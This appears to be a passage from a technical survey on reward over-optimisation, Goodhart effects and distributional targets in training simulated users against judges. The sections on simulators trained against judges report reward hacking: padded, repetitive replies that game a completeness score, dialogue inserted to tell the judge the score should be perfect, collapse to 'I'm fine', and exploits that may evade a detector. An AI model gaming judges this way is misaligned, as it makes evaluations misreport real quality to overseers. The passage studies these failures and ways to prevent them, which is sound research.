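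Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 by this formula, and keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, and it still fit. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to produce the same improvement and the same deterioration, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimised.

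Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Larger policies started with higher gold scores and gained less, but didn't over-optimise noticeably more.

A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the best gold score achievable at that divergence. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they tested it with only one policy size and one proxy size. Still, it fits the earlier argument that a penalty doesn't identify where to stop training a simulator.

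They also sorted their results by Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero, then the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score $m$ is

$$E[G \mid M = m] = m\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When the noise and the true score have equal variances, half of any improvement in the proxy is real. This noise never makes further optimisation harmful, so it can't explain a falling gold score. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall mainly to extremal effects. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and go on rewarding length past the point where it helps.

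The distribution of the errors matters, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the measure as the sum of goal and error. It shows that when the errors follow a power law and have a heavier tail than the goal, measure and goal can be negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases. A judge that is usually accurate but very occasionally makes a huge error might behave like this. This can happen only if scores can go very high, so it is a bigger concern for reward models with open-ended output than for judges that choose from five levels.

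### Corrections and extensions since 2022

The formula for best-of-n gives only an upper bound on the true divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* with a counterexample that has two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large $n$ becomes, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each individual output is improbable and no two outputs get the same score.

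The formula assumes that no two messages tie, but coarse per-turn scores produce ties. In the frustration example, keeping the angriest of four human-like messages raises the average anger level from 0.88 to 2.08, at a divergence of 0.58 rather than the 0.64 the formula gives. With larger $n$, the true divergence cannot exceed 3.5, which is the divergence of a simulator that is furious in every turn. A developer who relied on the formula would therefore overestimate how far the simulator had moved in KL terms, even though four samples were enough to more than double the average anger level.

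The order of the two distributions matters even more. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of $n - 1 - \log n$ for the reversed divergence, which is large when the optimised model rarely produces things that the original model often did. For the best of 100, the usual bound is 3.6 and the reversed one is 94. A model can therefore have a modest KL divergence in the usual direction and still have lost nearly all of much of its ordinary behaviour, which is what a check for lost variety should detect.

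Over-optimisation can happen without a reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, the best known being Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them on summarising Reddit posts, using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence increased, and runs with loose KL limits often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning matched these results well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ did about equally well, so the curve's exact form probably doesn't mean much.

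Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to finite preference data, which many different models can fit equally well. Their smallest example has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one preference for A over B and one for B over A. A model that splits its output evenly between A and B achieves the lowest possible loss, but so does a model that always answers C, which never appears in the data.

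What was missing was an account of how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Gao and colleagues varied the amount and found that more was better, but they couldn't fit a clean law to it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. Suppose gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons, a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, and the policy may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ from where it started. The expected gain in gold reward is then at most

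$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

While the KL divergence $K$ is smaller than the logarithm, the limit grows with the square root of $K$, which explains the initial rise in the earlier curves. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The sensible amount of optimisation therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

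Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons in their experiments. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for the square root of $M$. Plain $\log M$ did about as well, at 99.0%, but the predicted square root of $\log M$ fit clearly better for larger proxies. The researchers trained no policies and collected no human labels. They selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already produced, so the law still needs testing in a reinforcement-learning run. The law also covers only the best gain available, so the earlier curves are still needed to describe the decline after the peak.

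### Where a simulator's value peaks

In all of these experiments, a higher gold score is better by definition. This convention is reasonable for an assistant. Particular traits, such as the length of its answers, can go too far, but researchers usually assume that some overall quality underlies these traits and that more of it is always better, as with correctness.

A user simulator is most valuable when it matches real people, and Wang and colleagues build this into their reward. Their judge compares a simulated response with the real user's and rates from 1 to 7 which one the person wrote, where 7 means the simulated one looks much more authentic. They count every rating above 5 as a 5, reasoning that a simulator shouldn't be much "more human" than actual humans and that such ratings probably indicate an exploited judge, which they had seen in preliminary runs. The cap is still one point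 above the middle of the scale, so a response that looks slightly more authentic than the real one earns more than one that looks equally authentic.

The peak changes the expected shape of Gao and colleagues' curves. If the reference model already matches people exactly, $d^2$ is the KL divergence between the simulator and people, and the horizontal axis of the graph directly measures lost realism. Frustration training then has no useful early phase, because the simulator is most realistic at $d = 0$.

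If the reference model is too calm, realism would rise until the simulator reaches the human level and then fall, producing the familiar hump. The judge in this example is perfect, so a hump alone doesn't show that a judge is faulty.

Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out another source of over-optimisation, a mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. A gold model can't reveal this mismatch because it supplies the labels. A wrong target is a mismatch of this kind. It also reverses the practical advice from Aouad and colleagues that a better-informed judge justifies a larger KL budget. A developer who applied this rule to a frustration score would collect more ratings, trust the judge more, and train the simulator further from how people behave.

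### Would a better score remove the problem?

A better score would largely solve the problem when the measure is faulty, although the logarithm in the new scaling law suggests that collecting more data will improve the score slowly. When the target is wrong, measuring frustration more accurately doesn't help, but a score that peaks at the human level of frustration does correct the average.

The objection fails for lost variety, at least when the score gives each output a fixed value. Maximisation favours whichever outputs score highest, so the human mix is optimal only if everything people do earns the same top score. In the frustration example, all five levels would have to score equally, and a simulator that was always calm would then score just as well as one that copied people. Such a score can exclude outputs that no human would produce, but it can't determine how often the others should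 occur.

The same limit applies to the reward that Wang and colleagues use. Their judge is a fixed model, so in a given context each possible response has an average rating against the replies the user might have given. The optimum is the response with the highest average.

A defender of better scores can reply that one best response per context still produces a varied population if the simulator's profile and the conversation history nearly determine what the person says, and the profiles are as varied as real users. This works for details such as a customer's order number, which doesn't need to vary once the profile has fixed it. It doesn't work for moods and phrasing, since Wang and colleagues themselves observe that the same person in the same context could say many different things.

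The other option is to replace fixed rewards with ones that depend on how often the simulator already produces an output. Gandhi and colleagues tried one such reward, the log-probability of real replies, as an alternative to their judge. Making a reply more likely increases this reward by less and less as the reply's probability rises, so the best policy produces replies in the same proportions as people do.

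## What simulators trained against judges have learned to do

To compare log-probability with a judge's score as ways to teach a model what people say next, Gandhi and colleagues trained the same small model on the same conversations with each. Training on log-probability made the model better at predicting people, but training on the judge's score made it much worse.

### Predicting the next line of a conversation

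The conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of short dialogues that people wrote about everyday subjects such as work, school and leisure. Its 11,118 training dialogues average seven or eight turns. Cutting each dialogue after every turn produced 76,052 examples, each pairing the conversation so far with the next line. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an assistant with 3 billion parameters.

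The judge's reward came from another copy of the same model, which compared each generated reply with the real one. It gave up to one point each for similarity of meaning and completeness (how much of the real reply's information the generated reply contained). Gandhi and colleagues optimised the sum using GRPO with groups of 16. They give the KL coefficient as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another, both of which are small. One version of the model replied directly, while another wrote out its reasoning first.

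For the log-probability reward, the version without reasoning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Reasoning complicates the calculation, because the probability of the real reply $y$ in conversation $x$ becomes an average over every train of thought $z$ that the model might have produced. They therefore maximised a lower bound, which sampling can estimate:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log E_z\big[p(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; E_z\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

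Training on the right-hand side makes the real reply more likely after whatever thought the model sampled. It also makes a thought more likely if the real reply was more probable after it than after the other 15 thoughts in its group. Nobody labels any thought as correct, so the reasoning is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that matters only through its effect on the reply. Larger KL penalty coefficients made training collapse, so the researchers set the coefficient to zero. The method presumably didn't need the penalty because the real replies already kept the model close to what people say.

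| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | As perplexity | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −3.56 | 35 | 36.5% |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | −1.72 | 5.6 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, reasoning as a latent variable | −1.24 | 3.5 | 49.75% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 81 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | about 27,000 | 0% |

The perplexities are conversions that assume per-token averages and natural logarithms. A perplexity of 35 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 35 equally likely tokens. The judge's reward rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and about 1.8 with it. Reasoning therefore produced the highest score and the worst predictions. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies whatever objective a model trains on, which fits all four results.

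Comparing log-probabilities is a little unfair, since two of the methods trained on them. The figure of −10.2 may also exaggerate the damage. If it is an average over sampled thoughts, like the bound above, it falls sharply when some of the model's thoughts lead to a reply other than the real one. Suppose half of a model's thoughts give the real reply a probability of 0.5 and the other half give it 0.0001. The average log-probability is about −5.0, although the reply's overall probability is 0.25, which has a logarithm of −1.4. But averaging over thoughts can't explain the drop from −3.56 to −4.4 in the model that didn't reason.

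The human study avoids both problems. Two annotators each saw 100 conversations per model, with the real reply and the model's reply in random order, and chose the more natural and appropriate one. A model whose replies were as good as the real ones would win about half the time. The study is small, and the gap between the two models trained on real replies is five judgements out of 200, so it is weak evidence on whether reasoning helped. Neither judge-trained model won a single comparison, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

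### How saying more earned a higher score

The judge-trained models wrote very long replies, repeated details back to the other speaker, asked unnecessary clarifying questions and copied recent turns word for word. Some replies put several alternatives in parentheses, which exposes a flaw in the completeness score. The score rewards a reply for containing the real reply's information and does not penalise extra information, so a reply that covers every possibility counts as complete whatever the person actually said.

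The similarity score should have penalised such replies, but it evidently didn't do so reliably, because even if every reply earned full marks for completeness, a total of 1.8 out of 2 requires an average similarity score of at least 0.8.

Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model then found other exploits, which they don't describe. All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that they couldn't use as the training judge because of its cost and rate limits.

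They had checked their judge, though only indirectly. Claude's ratings of similarity and completeness correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 on 50 samples, and the small judge's ratings correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 on 100 samples. Two correlations of exactly 0.5 are compatible with any correlation between −0.5 and 1 for the remaining pair, so this chain guarantees very little about how well the small judge agreed with people. More importantly, these samples came from before the model had learned to exploit the judge. (They also tried scoring intention and style, and dropped both because even Claude reached correlations of only about 0.35 with people.)

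Most of this looks like a faulty measure, since a better judge was harder to fool. But the completeness score also has the wrong target, because even a perfect judge would have to give full marks to a rambling reply that happened to include everything the person said. It is unclear whether the models lost variety, because log-probability falls either when replies are of the wrong kind or when they are of the right kind but too similar to each other.

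### Dialogue aimed at the judge

A larger judge doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate expert model for each of 23 tasks, starting from an 8-billion-parameter assistant and using no KL penalty. Some tasks had answers that a program could check, and GPT-5-nano usually judged the others.

One of the judged tasks was Sotopia, in which two characters negotiate, cooperate or argue, for example as a landlord and a tenant discussing rent. The judge scores the conversation on seven dimensions, including whether a character reached its goal, whether it kept its secrets and what happened to the relationship. The model learned to insert statements about the evaluation that a real person would not make, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. The fault is again in the measure, because the judge accepted the claim that the relationship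 had improved when it had not.

Zhou and colleagues used another language model to detect dialogue aimed at the judge, and penalised whatever it detected. The share of outputs flagged fell from roughly 20–25% to nearly zero.

The detected rate may differ from the true rate, however, because the same detector measured the problem and supplied the penalty. Suppose the model sometimes claimed a perfect score outright and sometimes had its character announce how much closer the two of them had become. If the detector recognised only the outright claims, the penalty would push the detected rate to zero while the announcements continued or increased. The reported results don't show that this happened, but a second detector not used in training, or a few people reading transcripts, would provide better evidence. If people read 100 randomly chosen conversations and found no lines of either kind,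 the true rate would probably be below 3%.

### Why one judge produced rambling and another "I'm fine"

*ODYSSIM* also describes the opposite failure to the rambling replies. In Humanual, a model writes emails, chats, book reviews and comments on the news as a particular person would. In CoSER, it plays a literary character. The judges for both tasks subtracted points for each mistake they found, and the models learned to give them less to check. Humanual replies collapsed to phrases such as "I'm okay" or "I'm fine", and the length of CoSER replies became badly distorted.

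The direction of these failures follows from the scoring rules. Suppose someone asks a friend about the weekend, and there are five details that the friend might mention, with probabilities of 70%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Real replies would then contain 1.5 details on average. Say that a simulator earns $g$ points for each detail that the real reply also contains and loses $c$ points for each one that it doesn't. Mentioning a detail with probability $p$ changes the expected score by

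$$g\,p - c\,(1 - p)$$

which is positive when $p$ is greater than $c/(g + c)$. A pure completeness score has $c = 0$, so the simulator should mention all five details. A pure error count has $g = 0$, so it should mention none. Both scores are monotone in how much the simulator says, and they point in opposite directions.

With $g$ and $c$ equal, the best reply mentions only the detail with a probability of 70%. The length is now roughly right, but the simulator mentions this detail every time and never mentions the others, whereas three in ten real replies leave it out. Balancing the two penalties therefore corrects most of the error in the average without restoring the variety. (The real judges are messier than this, since a mistake can also be a reply that contradicts the person's profile.)

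Replying "I'm fine" to everything shows both a wrong training target and a loss of variety. The judge's score was probably accurate, since the reply contained no mistakes, so a more accurate judge would not have helped. The reply is also one that people use, but they vary what they say far more than the simulator does.

Zhou and colleagues kept the judge but changed the scoring rule. They replaced error counting with rubric scores and, for Humanual, added rewards for matching the length of the real reply and sharing words with it. The collapse stopped and the lengths became much more realistic. This is a real improvement, though realistic length is weak evidence for it in Humanual, where the new scoring rewarded it directly. They don't report new exploits of the kind that followed Gandhi and colleagues' length reward. A reward for matching the real length is probably safer than one that favours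 shorter replies, because a simulator can't keep raising its score by making replies shorter.

Zhou and colleagues used the same scores again to select training data for the final *ODYSSIM* model. They drew eight responses to each prompt from the relevant expert, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned a single model on the 58,702 examples that remained after filtering. This is best-of-n sampling with $n = 8$, for which the usual formula gives a KL divergence of up to 1.2 between the selected responses and the expert's ordinary output. Any exploit that still scored highly would have been more common in the final model's training data than in the expert's own responses.

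The same judges that supplied the rewards also scored the models on the judged tasks, so a higher score there doesn't show that a model became more realistic. Results were mixed on the τ-bench customer tasks, which were not part of training. After this stage, an index of resemblance to real people rose from 67.1 to 75.4 for the 8-billion-parameter model but fell from 72.6 to 66.8 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The average over the 23 training tasks would have suggested that both had become better simulators, since it rose from 41.1 to 64.6 for the larger model and from 39.4 to 62.6 for the smaller one. The judges aren't the only possible cause of the smaller model's fall on τ-bench, because some of the training tasks had checkable answers and each model size had a single run.

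### Whether people were scored on the same scale

Detecting an overshoot requires scores for real human text. The main results in *ODYSSIM* for Sotopia, Humanual and CoSER compare models only with other models, so they don't show whether a simulator scores higher than people would.

Zhou and colleagues also measured human-likeness with a score that played no part in training. *HumT DumT* (2025) introduced this score, called HumT, which uses a language model to ask whether a text sounds more like something that a person said or something that came from an impersonal source. For a text $s$ it is

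$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{"He said" or "She said"})}{P(s \mid \text{"It said"})}$$

The final *ODYSSIM* model's average score, multiplied by 100, was 11.9, against 7.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring of the leading commercial models tested. The comparison includes nine models but no human text. Zhou and colleagues treat a higher score as more human-like, which is fair for models that sound like machines. But people also write plain, impersonal messages, so a simulator that never did would score higher than people do. Without the human average, it's impossible to tell whether 11.9 is too low, about right or too high.

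On the simpler features for which human text was also scored, the simulator differs from an ordinary assistant slightly more than people do. In a sample of 1,100 prompts, the median human response had 23 words and the simulator's had 18, compared with 116 for an ordinary Qwen3 assistant. Markdown formatting appeared in 2.9% of human responses, 1.6% of the simulator's and 22.8% of the assistant's. Stock assistant phrases such as "I'd be happy to" appeared in 6.4% of human responses and 3.5% of the simulator's. GPT-5.5, at 6.5%, was much closer to people, but a score that simply rewarded fewer assistant phrases would rank it below the simulator.

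These figures come from a model that had learned to imitate a large collection of conversations and other text, mostly from people but partly written by language models. It had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the figures are not evidence about over-optimisation against a judge. The differences are small, but they show how easily making a model less like an assistant can make it less like one than people are.

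The τ-bench comparison avoids the problem because it measures overlap with human behaviour. The final model scored 93.2 for how it reacts to the agent, while comparing one group of people with another gave 93.5. Pushing the model further in the same direction would eventually lower its score, because its behaviour would overlap less with that of people.

### Personas that never slip

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play a chat partner, a student and a therapy patient. The reward was the share of lines that a judge found consistent with the persona description, and the model could score highly without inventing a trick. They then generated 40 new conversations of 10 to 60 lines and scored them with the same measure.

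| Role | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After PPO | Fall in inconsistent lines, start to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 95% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 97% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 | 72% |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that inconsistency fell by over 55%, but they don't show how they calculated this. The closest figure in their results is a 58.5% increase in consistency for the chat partner, from 0.619 to 0.981. Counting the share of inconsistent lines, as in the last column, gives a larger reduction for every role. Almost all of the chat partner's improvement came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added only 0.001. Reinforcement learning mattered only for the student and the patient.

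Whether 0.994 is a good score for a simulated student depends on how consistent real students are, which the experiments don't measure. People rated the consistency of some of the models' lines but didn't supply conversations of their own for scoring. The student's persona is a preferred way of learning, such as lectures or interactive work. In the new 20-line conversations, the judge found no line that departed from it. Real students presumably try a different approach now and then, or go along with a teacher's suggestion to be polite.

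Some of the inconsistency was clearly worth removing. In one sample conversation, the persona is Ethan, who grew up in a small town in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery, but he introduces himself as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest. In another, a woman from West Virginia starts copying her partner's lines about the parks of Duluth. People rarely get their own home or job wrong, so a score that always rises with consistency does little harm for facts like these.

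The score treats moods and attitudes in the same way, but it is much less reliable for them. One simulated patient has imposter syndrome, attributes his success to luck and plays down his achievements. He tells the therapist that he feels he is on borrowed time and that one wrong move will bring everything crashing down. The judge marks this as inconsistent because it takes fear of failure to be the opposite of self-doubt. But fear of being found out is a large part of imposter syndrome, and when the patient says as much a few lines later, the judge accepts it.

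A judge that makes such mistakes would presumably mark down some of what a real patient said. To approach a perfect score, a simulator must avoid the good lines that the judge rejects as well as the bad ones. The judge also scores each line without the rest of the conversation, which may be why it marked down Henry, the guarded construction manager, for opening up to his therapist.

The measure is also generous to a kind of speech that people rarely use. Anaís, a social-work student from a Puerto Rican family in Chicago, gets a perfect consistency score in another sample conversation. Her persona includes dozens of details, from yoga to the poems of Pablo Neruda. In nearly every line, she talks about food as a way to connect people or bridge cultural gaps, and she twice thanks her partner for his interest in her story. Restating a piece of the persona is always consistent with it. (This conversation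 came from a model before training, so it shows what the score permits and not what training produced.)

There are some signs that more consistent simulators are less varied. Before training, Mistral-7B scored 0.955 for consistency as a chat partner and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.619. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute Llama's lower scores to its much more diverse dialogue. This is an impression from reading the conversations, and they don't report a measure of diversity before and after reinforcement learning. They did check that training left the model's general ability to follow instructions roughly unchanged, but a model can keep that ability and still simulate a less varied patient.

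The patient's imposter syndrome is an example of a faulty measure. Perfect consistency is probably also the wrong target for moods and opinions, but confirming this would require measuring how consistent people are. A loss of variety is also plausible, but nobody has tested for it.

### The missing controlled test

None of these experiments directly tests whether a monotone trait score pushes a simulator to show more of the trait than people do. Such a test would need a trait whose human distribution is known, and a judge whose ratings of that trait still agree with people's after the simulator has been trained against it. Several training runs would start from the same model and differ in length and in the strength of the KL penalty. People would rate the trait and the realism of the simulator's output at several points during each run.

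Gandhi and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, since they changed little besides the reward and had real replies for comparison. But their judge scored resemblance to a particular reply, not a trait, and it was easy to fool. Their result shows that training against a judge can make a simulator less like people, but not that training on an accurate trait score would. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou and colleagues changed several parts of the reward at once for Humanual, so their results don't separate the effects of the rubric and of matching length. Tang and colleagues had real human rates to compare with their shopping simulator, but its monotone term rewards choosing the right products, not showing more of a trait.

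The consistency experiment has the most suitable score, a single quantity that never falls as the simulator sticks more closely to its persona. But it includes neither a human baseline for consistency nor ratings of realism during training. It is unclear whether any experiment has combined all three, so the claim that simulators overshoot on an accurately measured trait still rests mostly on mathematical arguments.

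Part of the missing data would be fairly easy to collect. The 451 people who played τ-bench customers also had assigned roles, and a consistency judge could score how closely they kept to them. If they averaged 0.90, for example, a simulator trained on the same roles would reach that score at some point during training, and human raters could then say whether versions trained past that point still sounded like people.

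## Setting a distribution as the target

A distributional target is a goal stated as the frequencies with which behaviours should occur, such as half of all turns being calm and 3% furious. A simulator that copies people exactly meets this target, and one that is angrier than people misses it just as a calmer one does. Developers can train towards a distribution by maximising the likelihood of human data, by fixing the frequencies of a few chosen features, or by scoring a group of simulations together.

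### The likelihood of human data

Supervised fine-tuning already has a distributional target. Suppose people write message $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and the model writes it with probability $\pi(x)$. Fine-tuning minimises the average of $-\log \pi(x)$ over human messages, and this loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log \pi(x) = H(P) + D_{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of human messages, which measures how unpredictable those messages are. Training can't change it, so lowering the loss means lowering the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, which reaches zero only when the two match.

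On the frustration scale, the entropy of the human levels is 1.27, so a simulator that copied people perfectly would have a loss of 1.27. A simulator that is too polite, with 80% of its turns at level 0, 15% at level 1, 4% at level 2, 0.8% at level 3 and 0.2% at level 4, has a loss of 1.59. The simulator trained on a frustration score with β = 0.25, whose turns average 2.56, has a loss of 2.06, and one that is always furious has an infinite loss. The loss rises whether a simulator is less frustrated than people or more frustrated.

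The order of the two distributions in the divergence determines which mistakes it penalises most. If a simulator is like people except that it never produces the 3% of turns that are furious, the divergence from people to the simulator is infinite. If it writes gibberish in 10% of its turns and matches people in the rest, the divergence is 0.11. With the order reversed, the divergence is 0.03 for the simulator that omits furious turns and infinite for the one that writes gibberish. Likelihood training uses the first order, so it strongly discourages leaving out things that people do and only weakly discourages adding things they don't.

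Likelihood training doesn't prepare a simulator to continue from its own messages, and it doesn't let the developer directly control how often a particular behaviour occurs. If a fine-tuned simulator is still too polite, more training on the same transcripts may not correct it.

### Fixing how often a feature occurs

Rewards for single messages can't set how often a feature should occur, as Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, also point out. The alternative they build on comes from Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. The developer defines a feature $\phi(x)$, which assigns a number to each text, and chooses the average value the feature should have. Many distributions have that average. The method picks the one with the smallest KL divergence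 from the reference model, and it has the form

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$$

This is the same exponential tilt that a KL penalty produces, but the developer now solves for its strength, $\lambda$, instead of choosing it. If the reference model is the too-polite simulator and the feature is the frustration level, a $\lambda$ of about 0.86 moves the mean from 0.26 to the human mean of 0.88. Each extra level of frustration then multiplies a message's odds by 2.4.

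| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Mean level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too-polite reference model | 80% | 15% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.26 |
| Reference model reweighted with λ = 0.86 | 52% | 23% | 14% | 7% | 4% | 0.88 |
| People | 50% | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% | 0.88 |

The only human figure in this calculation is the mean, yet all five shares come out close. Khalifa and colleagues cite a theorem that makes it possible to measure how close. For any distribution that has the required average, its divergence from the reference model equals its divergence from the reweighted model plus the reweighted model's divergence from the reference. For people, this gives 0.324 = 0.003 + 0.321, so matching one average removes about 99% of the difference in frustration levels. (It does nothing about differences in wording between messages at the same level.)

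If the score is the level divided by 4, a KL penalty with β = 0.29 has exactly the same optimum as solving for λ. The two methods differ when the reference model changes. If the reference model already matched people, solving for λ would give zero and training would leave the simulator unchanged, but β = 0.29 would still raise the mean to 2.32. Korbak and colleagues observe that β has no clear meaning of its own.

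Matching the mean doesn't always work this well. Suppose the reference model is calm in 99% of turns and furious in the other 1%. Reweighting to a mean of 0.88 would make 22% of its turns furious. The remedy is to treat the share of each level as a separate feature with its own λ, but reweighting can't create levels that the reference model never produces.

To find λ, the developer samples texts from the reference model, gives each one the weight $e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$, and adjusts λ until the weighted average of the feature equals the target. This works poorly when the behaviour is rare. In 1,000 turns from the too-polite simulator, only about two would be furious, and about one in seven sets of that size would contain none. Each furious turn would have 31 times the weight of a calm one, so the estimate would depend heavily on a couple of turns.

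The formula defines a distribution but does not provide a model that can generate text from it. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a policy to approximate it. They sample texts from a second model, initially the reference model, and weight each text's update by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the second model. Whenever the policy gets closer to the target than the second model is, they replace the second model with a copy of the policy. If the second model matched the target exactly, this would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning on fresh samples from the target.

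One test used a GPT-2 model that wrote Wikipedia-style biographies, only 7.4% of them about women. With a target of 50%, training raised the share to about 36%. In another run with four targets, science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 31.6%, both with a target of 40%. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and business from 10.9% to 10.2%, both with a target of 10%. Every frequency moved toward its target but stopped short, by a wide margin for the rare categories. Still, a simulator that stops between the reference model and people is closer to people than before, which isn't necessarily true of one that goes past them.

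A further test shows why a model has to sample from the target distribution rather than maximise it. Khalifa and colleagues trained versions of a model to write texts that a classifier would label very positive, then drew 10,000 samples from each. With an ordinary reward and a KL penalty, two sentences made up 80% of the samples. When the reward was the target distribution's own weight for each text, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism. This is an especially bad case, but the distributional method used the same target and did not collapse onto its most probable text.

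The method can need many samples. Korbak and colleagues improved it by subtracting a baseline from the weights, as other policy-gradient methods do. With batches of 256 texts, the improved version took a million samples to make the word "amazing" appear in half of all texts, up from about one in 10,000. The original version never reached that share with batches of that size. Both sets of experiments used versions of GPT-2 and standalone texts, so they are limited evidence about simulated users who react to an assistant over many turns.

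### Scoring a group of simulations together

Another approach is to generate several simulations of the same situation and score them as a group. Traffic simulation is a well-developed example, because a self-driving car needs to practise among drivers who behave like real ones. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public competition that defines realism as matching the distribution of real driving. A simulator receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, then generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

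The difficulty is that the recording contains only one real outcome for each scene. The challenge therefore measures how probable the simulator made that outcome. For each road user and each feature, such as speed or distance to the nearest object, the evaluation program sorts the values from the 32 rollouts into bins. It then looks up the share of simulated values in the bin that contains the real one. If the real car was moving at a speed that fell in a bin with a quarter of the simulated speeds, that moment scores 0.25. The realism meta-metric combines these scores:

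$$M = \sum_f w_f\,(s_{f,1}\,s_{f,2}\cdots s_{f,n})^{1/n}$$

Here $w_f$ is the weight of feature $f$, and $s_{f,1}$ to $s_{f,n}$ are its scores for every road user and moment counted. The bracket and its exponent give the geometric mean of those scores.

This metric rewards variety. When the same motion-prediction model replanned ten times a second, 32 varied rollouts scored 0.421 and 32 identical ones scored 0.338. But the highest score in Montali and colleagues' results, 0.722, went to 32 copies of the recording, while the best entry scored 0.645. Entrants can't copy the recordings because the challenge keeps them hidden. Still, the result shows that a simulator can score high without matching the human distribution well, since the copies have no variety and can't react to anything.

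Even with the recordings hidden, the optimum differs slightly from the human distribution. Suppose a scene has one driver who would really collide 1% of the time, and the simulated driver collides with probability $q$. The expected collision score is $0.99(1-q) + 0.01q$, which is highest when the simulated driver never collides. Averaging the logarithms of the scores would put the optimum at 1%. The metric takes an ordinary average across scenes but averages logarithms within each scene, which reduces the problem in scenes with many road users.

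To use the metric as a reward, a developer has to divide credit for one group score among its members. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, do this by leaving out one rollout at a time. If $M_{-i}$ is the score of the group without rollout $i$, the rollout's reward is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} M_{-j} - M_{-i}$$

A rollout earns a positive reward if removing it would leave the group with a lower score than removing a member at random. Simulated customers show why this matters. Suppose that people get angry in 25% of conversations, and the score for a group is 1 − |share angry − 0.25|. In groups of four, the rewards are as follows:

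| Angry conversations out of four | Reward for each angry one | Reward for each calm one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.125 | −0.042 |
| 2 | −0.167 | +0.167 |
| 3 | −0.083 | +0.250 |

The same angry conversation is rewarded when anger is rare in its group and penalised when anger is common. A fixed score for each conversation can't vary with the group.

Small groups distort the target. The leave-one-out reward improves the expected score of a group with one fewer member, so with groups of four it improves the score for groups of three. A group of three can't be exactly 25% angry, and chance differences between groups lower the average score. Those differences shrink as anger becomes rarer, so the expected score peaks when the simulator is angry about 18% of the time. With groups of 32, the peak is at about 24%. Groups in which all four customers are angry, or all four are calm, give no reward in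 either direction, so a simulator that was already always angry would learn nothing.

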